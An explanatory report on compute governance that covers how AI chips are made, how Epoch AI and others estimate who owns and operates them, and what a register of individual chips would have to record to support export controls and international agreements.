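# Compute governance through the supply chain: what tracking AI chips and cloud capacity would require

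## What does it mean to track computing power for AI?

Compute governance is the attempt to oversee or steer artificial intelligence through the computing power that AI systems need. The field calls this power "compute", which can mean either a stock of chips or the arithmetic they perform. Companies that build the most capable models run tens of thousands of specialised chips for months to produce a model, then run more chips to serve it to customers. Tracking compute means recording how many of these chips exist, who owns them, where they are, who uses them and for how much work. Some laws already depend on this information. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips, and the European Union places extra duties on developers whose models took more than a set amount of computation to train. However, most of the information is in private companies' records.

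The idea took its present form in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper by nineteen authors from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, the University of Cambridge and elsewhere. In it, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argued that chips are easier to govern than anything else that goes into AI.

### Chips, operations and speed

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor that does the arithmetic for neural networks, the kind of program behind nearly all current AI. A neural network stores what it has learned in numbers called parameters, often hundreds of billions of them, and training or running one mostly consists of multiplying large tables of numbers. An AI chip does many of these multiplications at once. The best-known examples are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). GPUs were originally designed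 to draw images, and AI researchers began using them around 2010.

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of decimal numbers, and is the unit of computing work. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures speed. The two differ as kilometres differ from kilometres per hour, but writers often use "FLOPs" and "FLOPS" interchangeably, and *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026), a guide to compute accounting, warns that the confusion leads to errors of a factor of ten. A US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, used both units. It required developers to report training runs of more than 10^26 operations, and companies to report computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. A cluster exactly at the second limit, running at 40% of its rated speed, would take about 29 days to reach the first.

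Training produces a model. The chips pass text or images through the network, compare its predictions with the right answers, and adjust the parameters slightly, over and over. Inference is the use of the finished model, for instance to answer a question put to a chatbot. For a standard language model, training takes about six operations per parameter for every token (a word or fragment of a word) in the training data, and inference takes about two per parameter for every token it processes. Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, took about 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service. At two operations per parameter per token, the model would have to process about 50 trillion tokens before inference had used as much compute as training.

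Sastry and colleagues write that inference for all of a model's users generally uses many times as much computing power as training did, and they cite company estimates from around 2021 that put inference at 60% to 90% of machine-learning work. The same chips can do both, so a record of who holds them does not show whether they are being used for training or inference. The two have also become harder to distinguish, because some newer training methods have the model generate large amounts of output and learn from it.

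### From chips to training compute

A single multiplication connects a stock of chips with a trained model:

training compute = chips × rated speed × utilisation × time

The European Commission (2025) sets out this formula in its guidelines for developers of general-purpose AI models. Rated speed is the peak speed listed on the manufacturer's data sheet. Utilisation is the share of that peak that a real job achieves. It falls well short of 100% because chips wait for data from memory and for earlier calculations to finish. Erben and colleagues give a typical range of 20% to 60% for language models.

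A training run of 10^26 FLOP needs roughly 32,000 Nvidia H100s running for 90 days at 40% utilisation. An H100 is rated at about 10^15 FLOP/s for 16-bit arithmetic, so at that utilisation it performs about 4 × 10^14 operations per second. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, each chip contributes about 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP. A 10^25 FLOP run of the same length needs roughly 3,200 chips.

These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. Training runs for leading models usually last two to four months. A developer with 60 days and 20% utilisation would need about 96,000 H100s to reach 10^26 FLOP, while a developer with 120 days and 60% utilisation would need about 16,000. The number format also affects the chip count. An H100 works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so a developer who can train in 8-bit needs about half the chips for the same number of operations.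 The European Commission counts every operation equally regardless of precision, so two runs with the same operation count may have used very different amounts of hardware.

A chip count alone gives an upper limit on what the holder could train in a given time. Sales records can show the number of chips and their rated speed, but only the people who run the machines know how long a job lasted and how much of that speed it used. The developer can also estimate training compute by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of training tokens, then by six. In one of the Commission's examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens comes out at 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Erben and colleagues suggest that a regulator could compare this estimate with one based on chip use to check what a developer declares.

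The H100 still serves as a unit for measuring computing power, though Nvidia (2026) has its successor platform, Vera Rubin, in full production. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates how many AI chips exist and who owns them, converts each chip model into H100-equivalents by dividing its peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of the H100. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit makes it easy to add up different chips, but it leaves out memory and the speed of the links between chips, both of which affect how well a cluster can train a large model.

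### From design to data centre

Nvidia designs its chips but has no factory, so the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates them by printing their circuits onto silicon wafers. TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines to print the finest circuits, and only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines. Fabrication produces the logic die, the part of the chip that computes.

A logic die needs a fast supply of data, so the finished AI chip also contains high-bandwidth memory, made of stacked memory chips from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron. TSMC places the logic die and the memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, using a form of advanced packaging it calls CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). Epoch AI estimates that the logic die is fabricated about 16 weeks before the chip ships and packaged about 8 weeks before.

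Packaging is also a better place to count AI chips than fabrication. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that the four leading US designers of AI chips (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) used only about 11% of the world's most advanced logic wafers in 2024 and 2025, because phones, personal computers and networking equipment also need them. The same four companies took 80% to 85% of TSMC's CoWoS packaging, even after TSMC expanded its capacity.

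After the chip is packaged, a server maker installs it in a server with ordinary processors and networking parts. Nvidia's DGX servers hold eight such chips each. The server then goes to a data centre, sometimes through a distributor, and technicians connect it to thousands of others. Installation can take weeks or months after delivery, so sales figures include computing power that is not yet in use.

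### Five parties to one chip

By the time the chip is at work, up to five parties may have a claim to be the one that "has" it.

| Party | Relation to the chip | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | Designs the chip and arranges its manufacture | Nvidia, with TSMC as contractor |
| Buyer of record | Buys it from the maker | A server assembler or distributor |
| Owner | Holds title to the installed chip | Microsoft, or a joint venture with outside investors |
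| Operator | Runs the machines and controls access to them | CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI |
| Renter | Pays for time on the chip and decides what it computes | OpenAI or Anthropic |

One company can fill several of these roles. Google designs its own TPUs, owns them, runs them, and trains its own models on them. In other cases the roles are split between companies. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use, that investors may hold part of a data centre through a special-purpose company, and that Microsoft rents some capacity from smaller cloud companies and rents it out to its own customers. The smaller company operating the chips may then know only that it rents to Microsoft, while only Microsoft knows who is using the chips.

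The gap between the buyer of record and the eventual user is large enough to distort national statistics. In *Segment Information*, part of its annual report for fiscal year 2026, Nvidia estimates that 76% of its data-centre revenue from customers headquartered in Taiwan was attributable to end customers in the United States and Europe. Counting chips by the first buyer's location would therefore place many of them on the wrong continent. Estimates of ownership have to correct for this, and even Epoch AI assigns chips to owners informally rather than by strict legal title.

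### Why chips and not data or algorithms

Besides human talent, an AI model needs data, algorithms and compute. The idea that compute is the input to track predates 2024. Sastry and colleagues credit Tim Hwang with an early version in 2018, and a 2023 essay in the magazine Asterisk quotes OpenAI researchers who in 2020 described the materials of chips as "countable, trackable, and inspectable". Sastry and colleagues added a systematic case in their 2024 paper, arguing that compute is more detectable, excludable and quantifiable than the other inputs and comes from a more concentrated supply chain.

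Larger clusters are easier to detect because they need more power and space. By the paper's calculation, a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, storage and networking. On the same basis, the 32,000 chips in the example above would draw about 41 megawatts and the 3,200 chips about 4. The larger cluster needs a substantial power connection and a large building, while the smaller one could fit inside an ordinary data centre, so training runs quickly become harder to detect as they get smaller. Sastry and colleagues also concede that an owner could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial site. They add that most large data centres contain general-purpose hardware, so a satellite image may show the building without showing whether there are AI chips in it.

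Excludability means that whoever holds a chip can keep other people from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. A chip's capacity is also finite, so two users cannot use the same capacity at once. Data and algorithms are different because anyone can copy them at almost no cost once they are public. The paper's example is the US government's failure in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

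People can quantify AI hardware by counting chips and looking up their specifications, but they have no comparable measure of researchers' talent. Training runs are harder to quantify than hardware. An outsider who wants to know how much compute went into a particular model needs the duration and utilisation of the job, and has to get them from the operator or the developer. Sastry and colleagues are therefore too optimistic about training runs when they call computing power "easily measured, reported, and verified".

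Production of advanced chips is concentrated in a few companies. TSMC does about 90% of the world's advanced chip fabrication, by Epoch AI's estimate, and ASML makes every leading-edge lithography machine. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, where some of the paper's authors work, reports that each dual-use product on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some steps in the compute supply chain have one to three. The centre also reports that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of all high-end chips in 2022, so a government could keep records on them without tracking phones or games consoles. Sastry and colleagues accept that the market's concentration could change. It is also less complete in design than in fabrication, now that Google and Amazon have their own chips.

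### What a government would do with the records

The most immediate use of tracking is to enforce export controls, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does in the United States. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), divides the work into three checks: whether a chip has stayed in a permitted place, whether the company that acquired or accessed it is legitimate, and whether anyone is using it for a prohibited purpose. Checking location requires records of individual chips, since even a small shipment to a forbidden buyer is illegal. Checking purpose requires knowing who is renting the chips and what job they are running, which a list of owners doesn't show.

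Governments could also use the data to find developers whose compute use subjects them to legal duties, such as those above the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Losing track of a few chips hardly matters for this purpose, but regulators need to identify anyone who uses thousands of chips for one model, including a developer who owns none and rents from several providers at once.

An international agreement on AI would be the most demanding use of the records. Sastry and colleagues point out that arms-control treaties often depend on each side's ability to verify that the other complies, and they propose an international chip registry as one way to do this. Each party would want to know that the other's declared chips are where it says they are and that it has no large undeclared stock. The treaty's limit would determine how many hidden chips matter. If it forbade unapproved training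 runs above 10^25 FLOP, a hidden cluster of about 3,200 H100s would be enough to break it within 90 days.

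## Who owns the AI chips today, and how do we know?

Epoch AI estimates that Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle owned about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These five American companies are often called hyperscalers because they build data centres on the largest scale. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google alone owned the equivalent of around 5 million H100s, about a quarter of the total, which implies a world stock of roughly 20 million. All Chinese companies together held just over 5%.

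These figures are already out of date, because the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, as Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. At that rate, the chips sold during 2026 have more computing power than all earlier ones combined. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That is about half the TPU capacity Google held at the end of 2025, though some of the shipment may belong to Anthropic, which has ordered $21 billion of TPUs for itself.

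### From revenue to chips

Nvidia rarely says how many AI chips it has sold, but stock-market rules oblige it to report its revenue. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales explains how to estimate the number of chips sold from that revenue. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia took in $102.3 billion from computing products for data centres. Epoch AI uses the company's remarks to investors to split each quarter's revenue between chip models, then divides each model's share by an average price estimated from press and industry reports. For 2024, it estimates the price of an H100 or the closely related H200 at $25,000 to $32,000. At those prices, every $10 billion in sales of these chips represents 312,500 to 400,000 chips.

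Outsiders have had one good chance to check the result. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said that through October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100's generation) and 3 million of the next generation, Blackwell, excluding sales to China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million, so its total is within about 3% of Huang's, though the split between generations is less accurate. The check isn't fully independent, however. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that after the team fixed a programming error, the Hopper count came out above Nvidia's, and the team raised its price assumptions slightly in response.

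Google's chips require more guesswork, because Google doesn't disclose how many it has. Broadcom does the physical design of the TPUs, arranges their manufacture and charges Google for them. In 2024 Broadcom had $12.2 billion of revenue from AI semiconductors, and its managers said that custom chips made up 65% to 70% of such revenue, or $8 billion to $8.5 billion. Meta reported spending $987 million with Broadcom, which leaves about $7 billion to $7.5 billion for Google. Epoch AI then estimates what Google pays per chip from the cost of the parts and Broadcom's profit margin:

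price = production cost ÷ (1 − margin)

At a 60% margin, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500. Epoch AI's ranges for cost and margin imply a price between $9,800 and $14,700 for the TPUv7.

The calculation also depends on the mix of TPU generations that Broadcom shipped each quarter. Google publishes little about this, so Epoch AI relies heavily on conversations with experts. When Epoch AI revised the mix and the margins in January 2026, its estimate of the number of TPUs rose by about 5%, but its estimate of their total computing power rose by 36%. The estimate that Google owns a quarter of the world's AI compute therefore rests partly on private advice that other outsiders cannot check.

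A single disclosure can also change ownership estimates substantially. Epoch AI initially inferred from two data-centre sites that Amazon had about 2.5 million of its own Trainium2 chips. In February 2026, Amazon told investors that the number was just over 1.4 million. The correction cut the estimate by about 1.1 million chips, or roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI combines other analysts' estimates for Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips. Estimates for 2025 range from 200,000 chips, from the US Commerce Department, to about 800,000, from the research firm SemiAnalysis. The Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely within China. Cambricon, a smaller Chinese chipmaker, is publicly traded, unlike Huawei, and reports how many units it made and sold in its annual report.

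### Adding up different chips

Epoch AI adds up all these chips in H100-equivalents, which are based on each chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers. The H100's peak speed is about 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second. (Nvidia's data sheet gives twice that, but the higher figure applies only when the chip can skip zeros in the data.) The roughly 600,000 TPUv7s that Anthropic may receive in 2026 would count as about 1.4 million H100s.

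Epoch AI notes that the conversion to H100-equivalents is most accurate for training, which usually depends on raw speed, while inference often depends on memory. Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for China under US export limits, is an extreme case. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) reports that the H20 has one-seventh of the H100's raw computing power but performs about as well on some inference work. A million H20s count as about 140,000 H100-equivalents, so the total for China understates how many users those chips could serve.

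### From chips to owners

Nvidia told investors through most of 2025 that large cloud providers accounted for about half of its data-centre revenue, but it did not say how much came from each. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip owners uses analysts' estimates to divide the revenue. Bloomberg's analysts put Microsoft at 19% of Nvidia's total revenue, Meta at 9.3%, Amazon at 7.5% and Google's parent company at 5.6%. Data centres brought in about 88% of Nvidia's revenue at the time, so Microsoft's estimated share of data-centre sales was a little over 21%.

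Those estimates stop in January 2025, and Epoch AI extends them using the buyers' reported spending on equipment and buildings. If Meta had kept buying 11% of Nvidia's data-centre products, Nvidia's share of Meta's capital spending would have fallen in 2025. Epoch AI thought this unlikely during an AI building boom, so it raised its estimate of Meta's share of those products to about 13%.

Large buyers also pay less per chip. If hyperscalers make up a fraction *h* of the market and get a discount *d*, each dollar they spend buys (1 − *hd*) ÷ (1 − *d*) times as many chips as it would at the average price. With *h* at 50% and *d* between 5% and 10%, this adds 3% to 6% to their chip counts.

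CoreWeave is much easier to estimate because it disclosed both its chip count and its power capacity when it prepared to go public. During 2024 it added 197,000 chips and 290 megawatts, or 1,472 watts per chip including the rest of the computing equipment. For 2025 it reported only megawatts, so Epoch AI divided the new capacity by the estimated power needs of the chips Nvidia was then selling. This gave about 520,000 chips, including those waiting for installation. As a check, Epoch AI calculated that the installed chips should have earned about $4.9 billion in rent during 2025, and CoreWeave reported revenue of $5.1 billion.

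The quality of the evidence varies a good deal from owner to owner:

| Owner | Estimate for end of 2025, in H100-equivalents | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Google | About 5 million, including 3.1 to 4.5 million in TPUs | Broadcom's revenue, expert advice, analysts' estimates of Nvidia purchases |
| Amazon (Trainium2 only) | About 0.9 million | Amazon's statement to investors |
| CoreWeave | 0.81 to 0.87 million | Chip counts and power capacity in company filings |
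| xAI, the developer that merged with SpaceX | About 0.55 million | Capacity of its two main data centres |
| Chinese companies | Just over 5% of the world total | Sales of chips made for China, analysts' estimates of Huawei's output |

Epoch AI produces its ranges by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a value for each uncertain input, such as a price or a market share, calculates the chip counts, and repeats this thousands of times with new values. The median result is the headline figure, and the 5th and 95th percentiles are the ends of the range. Two companies' ranges can overlap even when it is fairly certain which company owns more, since an error in Nvidia's total would move both ranges in the same direction.

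The simulation covers only the uncertainty its builders allowed for, and its results look more precise than they are. Epoch AI's own newsletter has given the hyperscalers' share as "about two-thirds" rather than 71%.

### What the sales figures leave out

Nvidia books a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, often a server assembler. Epoch AI credits the chips to their expected final owner at that point. Because the servers may arrive later, its estimates can overstate what a hyperscaler holds in any one quarter. They also leave out chips Nvidia has not yet sold or delivered. Nvidia's inventory at the end of 2025 was worth $21 billion, about 30% of a recent quarter's sales.

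Epoch AI groups the owners of roughly a quarter of all Nvidia computing power as "Other". Together they probably hold 3 million H100-equivalents or more. Dozens of smaller cloud companies may own most of it. The group also includes research laboratories, ordinary businesses and many of the projects that Nvidia calls "sovereign AI", which governments outside the United States promote but companies mostly own. The lack of detail about these owners matters because smuggled chips appear to pass mainly through server assemblers and smaller Asian clouds.

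The ownership dataset doesn't record where a chip is, either. A Microsoft chip counts as Microsoft's whether it is in Iowa or Malaysia. In October 2026 Epoch AI therefore released a separate dataset based on customs records, which puts 72% of the AI compute acquired since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made there. China's share is higher by number of chips, at about 18%, because Chinese buyers rely more on slower models. Customs records are useful for locating chips because nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan, as 何 (2026) reports in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*.

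China's share is 10% by location, nearly twice its 5% share by ownership. The two datasets cover different periods, and the ownership share excludes smuggled chips, which Epoch AI estimates at 300,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that customs records also conflict. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in those two years, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

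Finally, a chip that OpenAI rents from Microsoft counts as Microsoft's in ownership figures. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates use separately, and its figures for five leading AI developers add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, less than a third of the world total. These estimates are much less certain than the best ownership figures. Google DeepMind, for example, could have been using between 1 million and 2.5 million, because Google doesn't publish how it divides its chips between research, products and cloud customers.

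### Counting from data centres

Researchers can also count chips by starting from data centres instead of sales. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for data centres describes how its researchers search satellite images for cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse. The researchers then count and measure the cooling fans. Nearly all the electricity computers use turns into heat, so cooling capacity gives an estimate of computing power. At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each implied 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the capacity stated in a permit. Local authorities also require permits for diesel generators, because the generators pollute the air, and these permits provide a further estimate.

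Epoch AI estimates the number of chips at a site by dividing the site's computing power in watts by the power that each chip and its share of the equipment need. The result depends heavily on the chip model. Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, has more power than xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis (1,037 megawatts against 946), but Epoch AI estimates that it has fewer H100-equivalents (818,000 against 1.1 million).

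Where the operator has not named its chips, Epoch AI infers the chip model from its ownership dataset, assuming that chips go into use a quarter after sale. The check is therefore only partly independent of that dataset. The power estimate comes from separate evidence, but a mistake in the dataset about which chips Google buys would also affect the chip count for Google's buildings.

The power estimates are fairly good. Epoch AI reckons that 80% of them fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, but it has made larger mistakes. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, its researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

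Epoch AI launched the dataset in November 2025 as the Frontier Data Centers Hub, covering 13 American sites with about 15% of the world's AI compute. By 3 December 2026, the dataset listed 96 sites and its share was 46%, with a 90% range from 30% to 79%. Many of the missing sites are probably below 100 megawatts. Amazon's standard buildings are hard to assess because they have no obvious cooling fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of chips.

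Coverage is thinner outside the United States, where permits are often harder to find. The method can still work in China. In November 2026, Epoch AI studied a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia and estimated its capacity at 7% of Colossus 2's (*AI data centers*). The Federation of American Scientists proposes satellite images as one way to monitor future AI agreements, arguing that permits and company publications are not enough by themselves (*Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*). That study's author had worked on Epoch AI's dataset, so it is not an independent assessment of the method.

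### Counting what owners announce

Pilz and colleagues instead relied on what owners had made public. They used company announcements, the Top500 ranking of supercomputers and records of trained models to compile a list of about 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to early 2025. They included a machine if, when it started operating, it had at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading AI supercomputer at the time. In this dataset, the United States had about 75% of total performance and China had 15%. Companies' share rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025.

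The list covers only an estimated 10% to 20% of the world's capacity, and its coverage is very uneven. Pilz and colleagues found 20% to 37% of all H100s and under 4% of Google's TPUs, and they could not confirm that any of the roughly one million H20s were part of an operating machine. The list includes about 43% of Meta's reported chips and none of Tencent's. Nvidia's customers often publicise a large new machine to attract business or investors, while Google has little reason to announce more than a few of its machines.

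Pilz and colleagues consider the overall distribution broadly representative. This is plausible for countries, since the customs data later gave a similar American share, but less plausible for types of owner. The list includes almost no TPUs, which make up about a fifth of the world's AI compute by Epoch AI's later estimate. Public laboratories also tend to announce their supercomputers, so companies' true share was probably above 80%.

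### Where public estimates stop

Outsiders can establish the broad distribution of AI chips without legal powers. Even if Chinese companies held 1.6 million H100-equivalents of smuggled chips, the top of Epoch AI's estimated range, their share at the end of 2025 would have been about 13%, well below Google's. Outsiders can also find most of the largest data centres and follow their construction. But much of their evidence exists because of laws made for other purposes, such as laws on company accounts, air pollution and customs. Where such laws don't apply, or nobody publishes the records, the estimates are much weaker.

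Public estimates are little help in finding a particular cluster. A cluster of 3,200 H100s could complete a 10^25 FLOP training run in 90 days, but it would make up only about 0.016% of a world stock of 20 million. The uncertainty about Google's TPUs alone is more than 400 times the size of that cluster. A search for large cooling systems would probably miss it too, because it would draw only about 4 megawatts.

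Compulsory reporting would be needed to establish who holds a particular chip, who makes up "Other", and who rents which machines. Companies already have some of this information. Nvidia estimates how much revenue comes from its indirect customers using purchase orders, product specifications and internal sales data, and a government could require it to hand over the breakdown. That would replace much of the analysts' guesswork about hyperscalers. But because Nvidia's figures are themselves estimates, a reporting duty would also have to cover the assemblers and distributors that deliver the servers.

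## What would a register of AI chips have to record?

A chip register records individual AI chips, their owners and their transfers. No government appears to keep one, although companies already hold most of the information it would need. Chip designers have sales ledgers, server makers have parts lists, and data-centre operators have inventories. But each company's records cover only its own part of a chip's history. Since 2023, researchers have published several designs for combining these records. All of them record a number and an owner for each chip, but they differ on what else to record and who should keep the register.

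### From a list of owners to a full history

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) set out one of the first detailed designs for a chip register, as part of a plan for checking how companies train their models. Inspectors would examine a random sample of a company's chips for traces of forbidden training runs. The sample would prove little if the company had chips the inspectors didn't know about, so the plan includes a directory of who owns each chip.

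The directory starts at the factory, where inspectors would count the chips that each production line makes, perhaps with continuous video of the key machines, an approach borrowed from the oversight of nuclear fuel production. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make chips at the 14-nanometre generation or finer. A larger number of companies cut and package the wafers, so a chain of custody would record each transfer of wafers and dies and make the latest holder responsible for any that go missing. When a finished chip reaches its final owner, the directory links the chip's serial number to that owner, who must report any later resale or damage. Inspectors can test the directory by choosing chips at random and asking to see them. A matching serial number shows that the owner still has the chip.

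Shavit's directory would need a consortium of governments. *Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy* (Cheng, 2024), a report for the research group Convergence Analysis, described a version that the United States could start alone. Makers would register each high-end chip with BIS, and companies would report transfers, as American firms already do for military equipment under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations. At the time, Nvidia and AMD had more than 95% of the market, and most other designers rented out their chips instead of selling them, so registering chips at manufacture would have required only two or three companies to cooperate. That number is slightly higher now that Anthropic has ordered Google's TPUs for itself instead of only renting them.

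Later designs record more. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds each chip's location and proposes a separate register of data centres, including some that have no AI chips but could later house them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds each chip's declared purpose. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) tracks each chip until it is destroyed and compares the register to nuclear material accountancy, in which plant operators account for the uranium and plutonium they hold. An online proposal, *ohgood a coordination body for compute governance*, would have a non-profit keep the register and record rentals as well as sales.

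Of these additions, a chip's owner is more useful to record than its renter or purpose. A chip has only a few owners in its life, so a few updates keep the ownership record accurate. Renters can change within hours, and the same chip can train a model in the morning and serve customers in the afternoon. A central record of renters or purposes would soon be wrong, and cloud providers' own customer records are a better source for both.

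*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates a register of owners and locations as highly feasible in less than a year. That is plausible for the database itself, since a few million entries is small for a commercial database, but making the entries accurate would take longer. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* compares its register to how the satellite operator Intelsat tracks satellite ownership, but notes that AI chips are portable and that companies make millions of them a year. It says such a register could become "symbolic rather than operational" without routine checks.

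### Who has the records now

No single company has all the information a register would need.

| What to record | Who has it now | Where the record breaks off |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying number | Designer and server maker | Someone swaps a label or copies a number |
| Model and rated speed | Designer | Rarely, once the number is reliable |
| Each transfer | The seller and buyer in that sale | A distributor sells to a reseller the designer has never dealt with |
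| Legal owner | The owner and its lenders | A special-purpose company holds the title |
| Beneficial owner (whoever ultimately controls the legal owner) | The owner, and some company registries | A front company hides the real buyer |
| Site | Operator | The owner moves the chip after delivery |
| Cluster the chip belongs to | Operator | The operator rearranges the network |
| Failure or scrapping | Operator, and the maker if the chip goes back under warranty | The owner reports a working chip as broken |

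The identifying number is useful only if it is hard to transfer to another chip. A printed serial number is easy to copy. Makers often also burn a number into the chip that software can read, but a dishonest owner could alter the software to report a different one. A secret key inside the chip gives better protection. The register's operator would send the chip a random number, the chip would sign it with the key, and the operator would check the signature against a public record made at the factory. Shavit warns that a skilled attacker could still extract the key, and Convergence Analysis left hardware security features out of the policy it considered likely because they are hard to build and can probably be bypassed. A copied number can be detected if it turns up in two places, but not if the original chip is broken or hidden.

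Transfers are a bigger weakness. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that a chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. Each sale is an opportunity for smuggling. Existing export reports would not fill the gaps. BIS requires some exporters to report an item's control category and the number of units in a shipment, but nobody can use that information to follow an individual chip after it leaves the country.

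A register could instead require the seller to report each sale and the buyer to confirm it. If a company reported selling a chip and no buyer confirmed receiving it, the mismatch would show up within days. Juniewicz found a clue of this kind by comparing Chinese and Malaysian customs records. With serial numbers, investigators could trace a mismatch to particular chips and companies.

Buyer and seller can both report a sale truthfully without revealing who controls the chips. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. A register that listed only legal owners would have shown nothing wrong. In January 2025, BIS published a rule to make chip fabricators vet new customers more carefully and to improve reporting on the riskier ones (Federal Register, 2025). BIS's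 *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect in November 2026, also requires exporters, foreign fabricators and data centres to check for direct or indirect ownership by anyone in China or other countries under a US arms embargo.

IAPS recommends software that searches corporate filings for such links before a chip leaves the country, but notes that the software doesn't help with monitoring the chip afterwards. A company can gain control of 10,000 chips by buying the company that owns them, without anyone selling a chip. A register that owners update only when they sell chips would miss this change, so owners would also need to report changes in who controls their company.

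The cluster matters because 10,000 chips can train a large model on one fast network but not in 1,000 separate offices. Only the operator knows how the chips are connected. The boundary between clusters is also hard to define. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the November 2026 rule combines "linked data centers" that share resources and balance work as a unified whole, and it advises companies with several sites to check whether the rule would combine theirs.

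### Sales between foreign companies

The United States can order Nvidia and AMD to report their own sales. It has less power over a sale from a distributor in Singapore to a data centre in Malaysia. In 2024, Convergence Analysis found no precedent for making two foreign organisations report a transfer between them. BIS could try to require such reports by expanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends US export controls to goods made abroad with American technology, and by denying future American chips to anyone who refused. Convergence Analysis expected allied governments to object strongly.

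ITI, an American trade group whose members make chips, servers and cloud services, has a related objection. It opposes the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require companies to track exported AI chips. It argued in DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* that a government mandate would make American technology look like an instrument of the US government and drive foreign customers to other suppliers. The concern is reasonable, even though ITI's members have an obvious interest in the matter, because a foreign company might well prefer not to report its computing power to the US government. A register run jointly by several governments would reduce this problem but take longer to set up.

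BIS has since asserted authority over transfers abroad, but only in selected countries and for selected uses. Its November 2026 rule requires a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, or to resell them there, unless the recipient has its headquarters in the United States. If it does, the exporter or reseller must file a report instead. The rule also covers some changes in how a foreign data centre uses its chips, even if the current holder took no part in the original sale. It does not create a continuous record of each chip.

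### Balancing the books

The basic test of a register is whether its numbers add up:

chips made = chips in stock + chips in use + chips retired + chips unaccounted for

Chips in stock are still with makers, server assemblers and distributors, or on their way to a buyer. Nuclear inspectors balance uranium in much the same way, but small discrepancies are normal because they have to weigh and sample a bulk material. Chips have individual serial numbers, so an accurate register could balance exactly. If it didn't, the serial numbers would show which chips were missing and who last had them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes holding that last owner responsible, which would give every company in the chain a reason to be careful about its buyers.

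Suppose that Nvidia has made 1 million H100s, and that the register shows 60,000 in stock, 900,000 in use and 30,000 retired. The remaining 10,000, or 1%, are unaccounted for. At 40% utilisation, these chips could perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days:

10,000 chips × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 3 × 10^25 FLOP

That is three times the European Union's threshold. The same chips could match the training compute of Meta's Llama 3.1 in just under four months. A register can therefore account for 99% of chips and still miss enough for a large training run. To rule out a hidden cluster of 3,200 H100s, which could reach 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, it would have to account for about 99.7% of the million.

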